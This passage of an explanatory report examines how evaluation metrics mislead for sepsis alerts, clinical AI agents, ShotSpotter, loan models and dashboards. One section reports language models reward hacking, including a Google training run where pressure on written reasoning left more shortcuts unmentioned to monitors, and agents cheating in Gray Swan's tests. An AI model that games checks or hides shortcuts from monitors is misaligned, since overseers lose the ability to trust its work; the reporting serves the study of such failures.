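The Tufts figures give 0.62 × 0.033 = 0.0205 correct alerts per patient and 0.124 × 0.967 = 0.1199 false ones. The PPV is 0.0205 ÷ 0.1404, or 14.6%, which means about six false alerts for each correct one. Tuttle and colleagues report 14.5%, and the difference comes from rounding.

The same formula is easier to read as a ratio:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = (s ÷ (1 − c)) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

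The first factor is 5 here, because the model flags 62% of patients with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it. The second, the odds of sepsis before an alert, is about 1 to 29. An alert therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 6, so alerts are informative even though most are wrong.

Even if the model detected every case, the PPV would rise only to about 22% if specificity stayed the same. For half of the alerts to be correct at the present sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 98%.

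Prevalence matters just as much, and a developer can change it by choosing the test cases. If a company tested this model on 500 patients with sepsis and 500 without, the PPV would be 83% at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital relying on that figure would expect about five in six alerts to be correct, when in practice about one in seven would be.

### Counting patients or counting scores

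The 14.5% is a share of patients, but the model scores each patient many times, so staff may get several alerts about one person. Tuttle and colleagues therefore analysed the same hospitalizations in two ways.

In the per-patient analysis, each patient contributed one score. For patients with sepsis it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. In the per-prediction analysis, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

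An invented patient shows how the same scores can produce these results. She develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and her score is above the threshold only at the hourly checks from hour 20 to hour 25. She counts as a success per patient, because her highest score in the eight hours before onset crossed the threshold. Counted per prediction, the alerts at hours 20 and 21 are false because sepsis is more than eight hours away, the four alerts from hour 22 to hour 25 are correct, and the four checks after that are misses. With muting, the false alert at hour 20 silences the system until hour 28, when her score is back below the threshold, so staff never receive a correct alert.

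Taking the highest score favours the model because the analyst, unlike anyone at the bedside, already knows when sepsis began and can look for a high score just before it. The count leaves out false alerts from earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis, such as those at hours 20 and 21. Patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alert because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues add that the sensitivity describes an eight-hour window and the specificity a whole stay. Each measure makes sense separately, but the researchers argue that an AUROC built from both does not match any decision a clinician faces.

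Length of stay can also lower a model's measured performance, as it did in Kamran and colleagues' test of version 1, where patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high score. The Tufts study, by contrast, included everyone who came to the emergency department, and many of them went home within hours.

The per-prediction method also has weaknesses. Its results depend on the time window and, the researchers concede, are harder to interpret clinically. If the window in the invented case were 12 hours instead of eight, the alerts at hours 20 and 21 would count as correct, and a doctor might well have found them useful. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that neither method is definitive and recommend reporting per-prediction results alongside the usual ones.

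The figure of 0.62 may also be low because the Tufts hospitals used Epic's general version of the model without retraining it on their own patients. The researchers cite a study of a locally trained copy whose AUROC was 0.89 per hospitalization and still 0.84 per prediction.

Their averaging is also strict. They calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then took a weighted average. Sepsis began in the first 12 hours in 72% of cases, and scores were also highest early on. That pattern raises an AUROC that pools all hours, but not one that compares patients at the same hour.

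Muting doesn't change the scores, so the further drop to 0.53 comes from which alerts get through. Tuttle and colleagues think the drop probably happens because early false alerts silence later correct ones, as in the invented case, but they did not test this separately.

### A high AUROC with a PPV of 2%

In their 2026 study of 227,091 encounters, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUROC but an equally low PPV. All four health systems had retrained version 2 on their own patients. The researchers took each site's threshold for catching 60% of encounters with sepsis, applied it to individual scores, and checked whether sepsis began within four hours.

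| Health system | AUROC per encounter | PPV per encounter | AUROC per score, 4 hours | PPV per score, 4 hours | Flagged scores per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 0.75 | 2% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 0.82 | 2% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 0.86 | 4% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 0.86 | 2% | 43 |

Sensitivity also fell. The thresholds that caught 60% of encounters with sepsis flagged only 25% to 44% of the scores within four hours of onset.

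MetroHealth had the highest AUROC per encounter but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of its encounters, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's. A buyer who compared only AUROCs would wrongly expect MetroHealth's staff to see fewer false alerts for each true one than Oregon's staff.

The PPV and AUROC can move in opposite directions when only the time window changes. At Emory, extending the window from four hours to the rest of the stay raised the PPV per score from 4% to 14% but lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. A longer window raises the PPV because more scores are followed by sepsis within it. But many of those scores come days before onset, when the patient may show no sign of sepsis yet, so the model ranks them poorly and the AUROC falls.

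The right window depends on what the alert is for. Wong and colleagues suggest that the long window suits steps that apply to the whole stay, such as adding a patient to a sepsis watchlist. Over that window, staff would deal with four to eight flagged scores for each correct one. If an alert should send a doctor to the bedside immediately, the four-hour figures are closer to what the doctor will experience.

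Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. They still recommend silencing to reduce the burden on staff, but the Tufts results suggest that it can hide the alerts staff most need. A hospital could check its own records for both effects by counting how many alerts a silence removes and how many sepsis cases then have no alert in the hours before onset.

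### Cases left out of the calculation

The sensitivity of 60% covers only the cases that Wong and colleagues could score. They followed Epic's advice to disregard first-hour scores without a blood count, which excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases across the four sites.

A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the system will flag in time should count the excluded patients as missed. At Michigan, where 30.1% were excluded, the model catches 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or 42% of all cases. At Emory, where 9.8% were excluded, it catches 54% of all cases. The researchers report the exclusions and warn hospitals about them, but someone who reads only the sensitivity would not know about them.

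The exclusion is reasonable for judging how good the scores are, since a model can't be wrong about a patient it has not yet scored. But who is excluded also depends on the hospital. Wong and colleagues note that health systems differ in how consistently they can complete a blood count within an hour, so a faster laboratory could let the same model catch more cases.

Exclusions can look negligible as a share of all patients. Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 hospitalizations in which the first score came at the onset of sepsis. That is under 0.4% of all hospitalizations but about 10% of the sepsis cases. Counting these patients as missed would lower sensitivity from 62% to 56%.

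### Averages that hide weak subgroups

An overall figure can also conceal a group for which the system works badly. Tuttle and colleagues broke down the per-patient results by age.

| Age | Hospitalizations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
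| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| All | 31,951 | 1,049 | 62.0% | 87.6% | 14.5% | 0.86 |

The AUROC was 0.75 for patients over 69, well below the headline 0.86, and more than half of the sepsis cases were in this group. The model wrongly flagged almost a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. The group accounted for a quarter of hospitalizations but about 60% of false alerts. Its PPV was the lowest of the three age groups, even though sepsis was ten times as common as in the youngest group.

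The model had the opposite problem in the youngest patients, raising few false alerts but missing about two thirds of the sepsis cases. This estimate is rough because there were only 54 cases, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. This group had the highest AUROC of the three, which shows how little AUROC reveals about performance at a particular threshold.

The overall AUROC can stay high even when the result for older patients is poor, because it compares patients across age groups. Many of the pairs it compares are easy to rank, such as an 80-year-old with sepsis and a 25-year-old without it. Ranking the Tufts patients by the three age bands alone gives an AUROC of about 0.68, although it cannot distinguish between patients in the same band. On a ward for older people, all the patients are in one band, so this ranking doesn't help staff.

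A check by sex and race alone would have missed this. The AUROC was 0.86 for both men and women and ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 across racial groups, with similar sensitivities. Wong and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it closely followed how common sepsis was in each group.

### Net benefit

None of these figures weighs a missed case against a false alert. Decision-curve analysis does so by calculating the net benefit:

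net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

TP is the number of true alerts, FP is the number of false alerts, n is the number of patients, and t is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to act, such as the 10% in the ovarian tumour example. At that threshold, a false alert subtracts one ninth as much as a true alert adds (0.1 ÷ 0.9). A net benefit of 7 per 1,000 patients is equivalent to finding seven true cases per 1,000 with no false alerts.

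The table applies the formula to the per-patient results at Tufts, with 650 true alerts and about 3,832 false ones. It compares the model with flagging every patient. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Lowest risk worth acting on | False alerts accepted per true one | Net benefit per 1,000, model | Net benefit per 1,000, flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | −9.6 | −209.0 |
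| 10% | 9 | 7.0 | −74.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 14.0 | −18.1 |
| 2% | 49 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 19.1 | 23.1 |

At this threshold, using the model is the best of the three policies for a hospital that would accept between about 6 and 68 false alerts per true one. A hospital that would accept only four is better off without the alerts, and one that would accept 99 is better off checking everyone, because it considers the model's misses worse than the extra work.

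A full decision curve plots net benefit against t for a system that alerts exactly when the risk exceeds t. That requires real probabilities, which the Epic model does not give, so the table keeps the alert threshold at 25 in every row. The loss in the first row therefore means that 25 is too low for such a hospital, but a higher threshold might still be worthwhile.

Net benefit also depends on whether alerts are counted per patient or per prediction. There were six false alerts for each true one when counted per patient, but 24 when counted per prediction. A hospital willing to accept up to nine false alerts for each true one would therefore see a net benefit by the first count and a net loss by the second. It has to decide whether to count the burden of a false alert once per patient or each time an alert interrupts someone.

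The formula gives every true alert the same value, even those that come too late to help. Among the patients the model correctly flagged at Tufts, the median warning time was two hours, and a quarter of the patients had 45 minutes or less.

### Correct verdicts from defective work

Some newer decision-support systems are AI agents that search a patient's record and report a conclusion. Scoring only the conclusion can hide bad work that happened to end in the right answer.

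*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 750 cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. In one type of case, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the patient's earlier creatinine level, compare it with every value from those 48 hours and check for long-term dialysis. It then answers yes or no, or explains that the data are missing or medically ambiguous. The test also lists shortcuts that agents must not take. A hypothetical example is answering yes because the chart contains a diagnosis code for kidney injury, without looking at the creatinine values. If the patient did have the injury, a test that scored only final answers would mark that as correct.

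In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on all the cases and found a disqualifying defect in 21.9% of the 12,000 runs. The rate ranged from 12.7% for GPT-5.5 to 30.0% for Kimi-K2.7-Code. When the researchers required both a correct verdict and no defect, success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 points, depending on the system. The drops were smaller than 21.9 points because some defective runs had also reached the wrong verdict and already counted as failures.

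The stricter standard also changed the ranking. On the half of the cases used for this comparison, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 tied for first with 75.7% of verdicts correct. Without defective runs, GPT-5.5 had 70.9%, Claude Opus 5 had 69.6% and GLM-5.2 had 66.1%. That put GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4, which it had beaten by almost three percentage points on verdicts alone.

Overall accuracy also hid differences between types of answer. Across all the systems, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time, but "medically ambiguous" verdicts were right only 34% of the time. The systems' average stated confidence differed much less, at 89% for "yes" and 80% for "medically ambiguous".

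Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave correct verdicts in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. The researchers calculated how many cases clinicians would need to review to reach a reliability target of 76%, assuming that they reviewed each agent's least confident answers first and got 90% of them right. Clinicians would need to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, whose confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

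These accuracy figures partly measure agreement with AI models. Three models supplied almost all the reference verdicts by vote, and two of them were also among the models tested. The researchers checked a sample against clinicians' judgments, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three models disagreed.

### Right once or right every time

Most tests of language models report how often a single try succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated tries (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

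The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they passed an average of 85.8% of families. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%. A company could truthfully describe the same model as perfect, 97% accurate or 86% reliable. The choice of measure matters even more for weaker models. All 12 models that the researchers compared in detail scored at least 98.5% on the most lenient measure, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

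The errors were not spread evenly. If a model made random mistakes on 3% of answers, it would get eight in a row right 78% of the time, and two tries at each variant already make eight answers. The actual figure, 85.8%, is higher, which suggests that the mistakes cluster in certain questions. Errors in visual perception, including many miscounted objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. Such clusters are a reason to report a decision-support system's results separately for each kind of task. Otherwise, a hospital that uses a model to read charts as images could rely on an average that comes largely from text.

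Rojas points out that small error rates also add up over several steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in about half of 23-step tasks.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong. This makes it harder than a random selection of easy questions, so the 86% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The test also contains only single questions, with no tools or long tasks, so it does not measure how consistently an agent would investigate a patient's record. A hospital could measure that by running the agent several times on the same charts and counting the cases in which every run reaches the right verdict.

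## Outcomes that the system changes or never records

A performance figure compares a system's output with recorded outcomes. Before launch, those records come from ordinary practice. After launch, the system affects them by influencing which outcomes people look for, which ones can happen, and which numbers people try to improve. The figure can then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

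### When silence counts as success

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts in a year and 400 of them are right. The vendor counts an alert as wrong only if a user complains about it, and users complain about 30 alerts. The vendor therefore reports 97% accuracy, when the true figure is 40%.

Let a be the share of alerts that are right and q the chance that a wrong alert draws a complaint. The vendor's figure is

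reported accuracy = 1 − q × (1 − a)

Here 30 of the 600 wrong alerts drew a complaint, so q is 5%. At that rate, the reported accuracy would be 95% even if every alert were wrong. It would also rise if users lost faith in the system and stopped complaining. With only six complaints, the vendor could report 99.4% for the same alerts.

Counting the unknown outcomes separately would be more honest. If staff have confirmed that 100 of 1,000 alerts were right and 30 were wrong, the true share of correct alerts lies between 10% and 97%. Investigating a random 100 of the other 870 would narrow that range a lot. If 34 of them were right, the overall estimate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

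### The dispute over ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter uses acoustic sensors and software to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, cited an audit that put the system's accuracy at 97%. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) analysed what followed the alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Of more than 50,000 alerts for probable gunshots, only about 4,500 led to evidence of a gun-related crime, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021).

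Even this low figure depends on which alerts go into the calculation. Fox News' *Chicago inspector general criticizes $33 million ShotSpotter system amid rise in shootings* gives the exact count as 4,556 and describes it as 9.1% of the 41,830 alerts that led to a police dispatch, but 4,556 is 10.9% of 41,830. The 9.1% matches the larger total of about 50,000.

The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm, had earlier found that 89% of police deployments prompted by ShotSpotter turned up no gun-related crime. The company commissioned an analysis that called the data behind this finding inappropriate. It also hired the firm Edgeworth to check the 97% figure. Edgeworth confirmed it, but ShotSpotter declined to share the underlying data, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*.

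In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking replies that the inspector general audited how the police used the tool, not how well the tool works, and did so with incomplete records. The inspector general had acknowledged that the records were incomplete. WTTW's *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* quotes the inspector general's caution that police records were so hard to match to alerts that it might not be possible to tell whether the system was worth its cost.

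The company is right that 9% is not an accuracy rate, because someone can fire a gun and drive away before officers arrive, leaving nothing for them to find. But the 97% is unreliable for the same reason if alerts are counted as correct unless someone shows otherwise. Officers who find an empty street can't tell whether the software mistook a firework for a gun, so they have little reason to report an error. If the remaining 3% are alerts that someone showed to be wrong, and the rate applies to Chicago, then about 88% of the alerts there were neither confirmed nor refuted, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 97%.

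The inspector general also found signs that officers may be policing areas differently based on how often they think alerts occur there. If officers search more people where alerts are frequent, they will find more guns there, including guns that nobody has fired. An area with just as many guns but fewer searches would look safer in the records.

### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when decisions by the system, or by the people it advises, determine which cases have an outcome. More thorough investigation would help with the gunshot alerts but not with loans, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay.

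Let Y = 1 if a borrower defaults, x the model's inputs, and S = 1 if the bank approves the loan. The bank can estimate P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1), the default rate among approved applicants with inputs x, from its records. To decide on a new applicant, it needs P(Y = 1 | X = x), the rate among everyone with those inputs. The two are equal only if approval is statistically independent of default among people with the same inputs.

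In an invented example, 500 people with low incomes apply for loans. A loan officer approves the 100 who bring a letter confirming a new job, and 10 of them default. The officer rejects the other 400, of whom 160 would have defaulted. The letters are not in the database, so a model trained on past loans predicts a 10% default risk for people with low incomes. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and approves every applicant, 170 of the 500 (34%) default.

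A test before launch would not have warned the bank. The test cases would also be past loans, which the officer had selected in the same way, so about 10% of the low-income borrowers among them would have defaulted, just as the model predicted. With 400 outcomes unknown, the true default rate for the whole group could have been anywhere from 2% to 82%.

The bank also can't tell which of its rejections were mistakes. Defaults show up in its accounts, but the 240 rejected applicants who would have repaid do not. A bank that judges its system by losses on approved loans can therefore improve the figure by rejecting more people, even if many of them would have repaid. Similarly, a welfare agency that investigates only high-scoring claims finds fraud only among those claims, so it can't calculate what share of all fraud the system catches.

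One remedy is to compare decision-makers who differ in leniency. If the bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, a lenient officer's loans show what happens to some of the people a strict one would have rejected. This comparison doesn't cover applicants whom every officer rejects, but the bank can learn about them by approving a few at random. In the invented example, lending to 50 of the 400 rejected applicants would produce about 20 defaults and show that the risk in this group is near 40%, not 10%. The bank can calculate the cost of 20 bad loans, but releasing prisoners or leaving patients untreated at random to improve a dataset is much harder to justify.

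### Predictions that cause or prevent their own outcome

Even a complete record may contain outcomes that the system itself changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model seems to work better than before.

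The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a model that flags 100 of 200 patients as likely to die. The first column shows what happens before anyone uses the model. In the second, doctors withhold a useful treatment from flagged patients because it seems futile. In the third, doctors respond to the flag by giving those patients effective extra treatment.

| | Before use | Treatment withheld | Extra treatment given |
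|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Deaths among 100 unflagged patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| Specificity | 57% | 80% | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Withholding treatment kills 40 people and improves all four metrics. When extra treatment saves 30 people, each patient the alert saves counts as a false alert because the predicted death did not happen, so all four metrics get worse and the AUROC falls below 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

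Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting. There are two groups of patients. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if one group does worse than before.

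Suppose the model predicts which patients have a better or poorer chance of survival, and the treatment helps both groups. If doctors treat only the patients with the better outlook, the gap in survival between the groups widens and the AUROC rises, so the model is always self-fulfilling. It is harmful if doctors used to treat everyone, because the group with the poorer outlook loses a useful treatment, but not if they used to treat no one, because then the other group gains one.

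The researchers consider eight combinations of earlier policy, type of outcome and change in AUROC. The AUROC rises in four and falls in four, and each group has two harmful cases and two beneficial ones. A hospital therefore can't tell from the change in AUROC whether the model helped or harmed patients unless it knows whom it treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. A high AUROC in earlier tests doesn't rule out harm either, because accurate and inaccurate models can both be self-fulfilling.

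Calibration is no better a sign of success. If the model in the table gave flagged patients a 40% risk of death, it was calibrated before use, and it stays calibrated only if 40% of them still die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally, for their setting, that if a model calibrated on past data remains calibrated in use, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where the treatment makes no difference. Hospitals usually treat a loss of calibration as a fault to correct, but in the third column it is a result of the lives saved.

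Retraining the model on the new outcomes could make things worse. After the extra treatment, the recorded death rate is 10% among flagged patients and 20% among the rest. A model retrained on these records, without information about who received that treatment, would predict a lower risk for the flagged patients than for the rest. If doctors then withdrew the extra treatment, deaths among the flagged patients would go back up to 40. In the harmful case, retraining would raise the predicted risk from 40% to 80% and make treatment look even more futile.

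These results come from theory and simulation, and the paper does not identify a hospital where a model harmed patients in this way. Its setting is much simpler than a real ward, where doctors treat some patients and not others and often overrule a score. But the conditions are plausible, since doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In the simulations, harmful models appeared even when the treatment helped on average and worked about equally well in both groups, and some raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

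Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that the Epic Sepsis Model's low AUROC at Michigan in 2021 (0.63) could mean either that the model generalized badly or that its alerts were preventing sepsis, in which case removing it would harm patients. Prevention is unlikely to be the main explanation, because it can't account for the drop in AUROC that Kamran and colleagues found when they left out scores from after the onset of sepsis. Preventing cases would have lowered the AUROC with or without those scores.

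Sepsis alerts can also change the record in ways that make the model look more accurate, because the Sepsis-3 criteria depend partly on what doctors order. Suppose 20 of 100 patients flagged by the alerts have sepsis. The alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and unnecessary antibiotics for 20 flagged patients whose organ dysfunction has another cause, such as heart failure. A computer that applies the criteria now counts 40 sepsis cases, so the measured PPV doubles from 20% to 40% even though the model's predictions have not improved.

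Regulators largely overlook these effects in their guidance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European drug regulators recommend monitoring medical AI after launch, but mainly for predictive performance. The researchers would rather hospitals tracked changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. They also suggest building models that estimate how a patient would do with and without a treatment. With such a model, the medical centre could have seen that patients with fast-growing tumours had the most to gain from radiotherapy.

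### Measures under pressure

A measure can also stop reflecting what it was meant to measure because people try to improve it or a training process optimizes it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Unlike a badly chosen proxy target, which is wrong from the start, such a measure may have been good until someone attached a reward to it.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis system raises 200 alerts a month, 40 of them right. Managers decide that a PPV of 20% is too low and promise the board at least 35%. The team raises the threshold, and the system now raises 60 alerts, 24 of them right. The PPV has doubled to 40%, but 16 patients with sepsis no longer set off an alert. The drop in false alerts may justify losing those 16 correct ones, but the managers now focus on the PPV, which can't show whether it does.

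Language models can respond to this kind of pressure without anyone intending it. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and the model can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning for such shortcuts, often using a second model, but they can catch only the shortcuts that the reasoning reveals.

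Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training a model directly on its written reasoning instead of on its answers alone. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which come from a training run that Google analysed afterwards. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who only counted the words related to shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

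The two increases compound. If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

Google's evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any released model. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run. Google's policy is to avoid training models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' results as a training signal, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

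Reward hacking is much rarer in some models than in others. The security startup Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and found a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Several other companies' models had rates of at least 10%. Gray Swan warns that even a low rate adds up, because agents get many chances to cheat. At 4.1%, an agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about twice a day.

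### What a randomized comparison can fix

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best way to show that a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which groups of doctors or other caregivers can see the model's predictions, then compare the outcomes of all the patients in both arms of the trial. This comparison works even when predictions cause or prevent their own outcomes, and nobody has to decide which alerts were correct. In the invented example, 60 of 200 patients die without the model, 100 die if doctors use it to withhold treatment, and 30 die if doctors use it to give more treatment.

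Randomizing access to a system does not by itself fix the other three problems. Randomly choosing which police districts receive gunshot alerts does not help officers determine whether a gun was fired. A trial could compare outcomes the city records in every district, such as how many shooting victims survive, but it would not show what share of alerts were correct. A bank could compare total profits at branches with and without its model, but it still would not know which rejected applicants would have repaid. To learn that, it would have to randomize some of the approvals.

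A trial also doesn't protect against Goodhart's law if it compares the groups on a measure that people are under pressure to improve. Suppose a hospital compares wards by how many sepsis patients get antibiotics within an hour, and rewards the wards that use the system for a good result. Those wards can improve their figure by giving antibiotics to anyone who might have sepsis. A count of deaths among all patients would be harder to manipulate, and a count of antibiotics given to patients without an infection would show how much unnecessary treatment came with the faster treatment.

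## Why dashboards and human reviewers miss the failure

Operators usually monitor a decision-support system on a dashboard and rely on the people who receive its advice to notice mistakes. Neither safeguard works well if it depends on the same information as the system.

### What a dashboard measures

A production dashboard typically shows availability, response times and failed requests, which describe only the software. A low sepsis score of 4 for a patient in septic shock still counts as a successful request. The dashboard also shows the number of alerts and how often users follow them. The number of alerts is a little more informative, since a jump can point to a problem, as in the first wave of COVID-19. But if a fault adds false alerts on one ward and suppresses correct ones on another, the total may not change.

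Some systems keep response times and error rates normal by giving worse advice. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When heavy load slowed the services supplying its data, it left out some inputs and switched to a simpler model. Both measures stayed normal, but some decisions were wrong. Another system used old or default values when a user-profile service stopped responding, and it wrongly approved some requests. Its logs showed no failures. The paper gives no figures for either case. An operator could look for both faults by counting decisions made with incomplete data.

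User acceptance seems closer to a test of the advice. Let a be the share of advice that is right, h the share of right advice that users follow, and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

acceptance = a × h + (1 − a) × w

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that users follow, helps reveal worsening advice only if users can already tell good advice from bad. Suppose users follow 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones. If the share of right recommendations drops from 90% to 70%, the acceptance rate drops only from 89% to 87%, although users now follow 24 wrong recommendations for every 100 the system makes, instead of 8. If they followed only 20% of wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate would drop from 83% to 69%, and someone would probably investigate.

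The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* recommends that hospitals also track accuracy and patients' outcomes, but notes that no off-the-shelf tool does this continuously. Most health care organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

### When the monitor reads the same feed

Even a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can fail if both rely on the same data. Suppose a faulty link drops abnormal laboratory results before they reach the patient's record. The sepsis model gives the affected patients low scores, and the software that counts sepsis cases finds no sign of organ dysfunction in them. Predictions and outcomes agree, so the dashboard shows the model as accurate.

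Public Health England (PHE), which collected England's COVID-19 test results, lost track of thousands of cases in a similar way in autumn 2020. The process used no AI, but it passed data along much as many decision-support systems do. Commercial laboratories sent PHE their results as text files. Software copied the results into Excel templates and loaded them into a central system, which supplied data to contact tracers and the government's dashboards, according to the BBC's report *Excel*. PHE's developers had chosen an old file format that holds only about 65,000 rows. Each case took many rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases, and the software left off the rest.

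A limit like this makes a growing epidemic look stable. Suppose a laboratory finds 1,200 cases on Monday, 1,500 on Tuesday, 2,000 on Wednesday and 2,700 on Thursday, and enters each day's results in a template that holds only 1,400 cases. The dashboard would show 1,200, 1,400, 1,400 and 1,400.

Published daily cases in the UK passed 6,500 for the first time on 24 September, then changed little and stood at about 7,000 on 2 October, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). According to TechRadar's *Outdated Excel spreadsheets caused thousands of positive Covid-19 tests to be lost*, the figure for 30 September should have been 3,049 higher, which would have put it near 10,000. Between 25 September and 2 October, Public Health England (PHE) reported 50,786 cases and missed 15,841, almost a quarter of the combined total. More than 75% of the missing cases came from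 the last three days, according to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020).

A range check on the dashboard would have passed these figures, because 7,000 was a believable number of cases. The contact tracers could not contradict that number, since they worked from the same feed. If they measured their performance by the share of referred cases they reached, the people missing from the feed would not have lowered that share.

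A daily comparison of the number of positive results in the laboratories' files with the number in the central system would have exposed the loss on the first day, because the laboratories' files were complete. Everyone who tested positive still got their result. PHE found the problem overnight on 2 October and had sent all the missing cases to the contact tracers by 1 a.m. on 3 October. It then split the data into smaller batches so that no template would fill up.

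The harm is hard to measure. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared areas that happened to lose many cases with areas that lost few, and estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. But the rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* included one natural experiment on a tracing-system failure and judged that the experiment's results did not suggest an effect.

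### How often failures raise no alarm

There is little data on how many failures monitoring misses. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people learned of the failure from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Without an alarm |
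|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, such as a test unlike real use | 5 | 5 |
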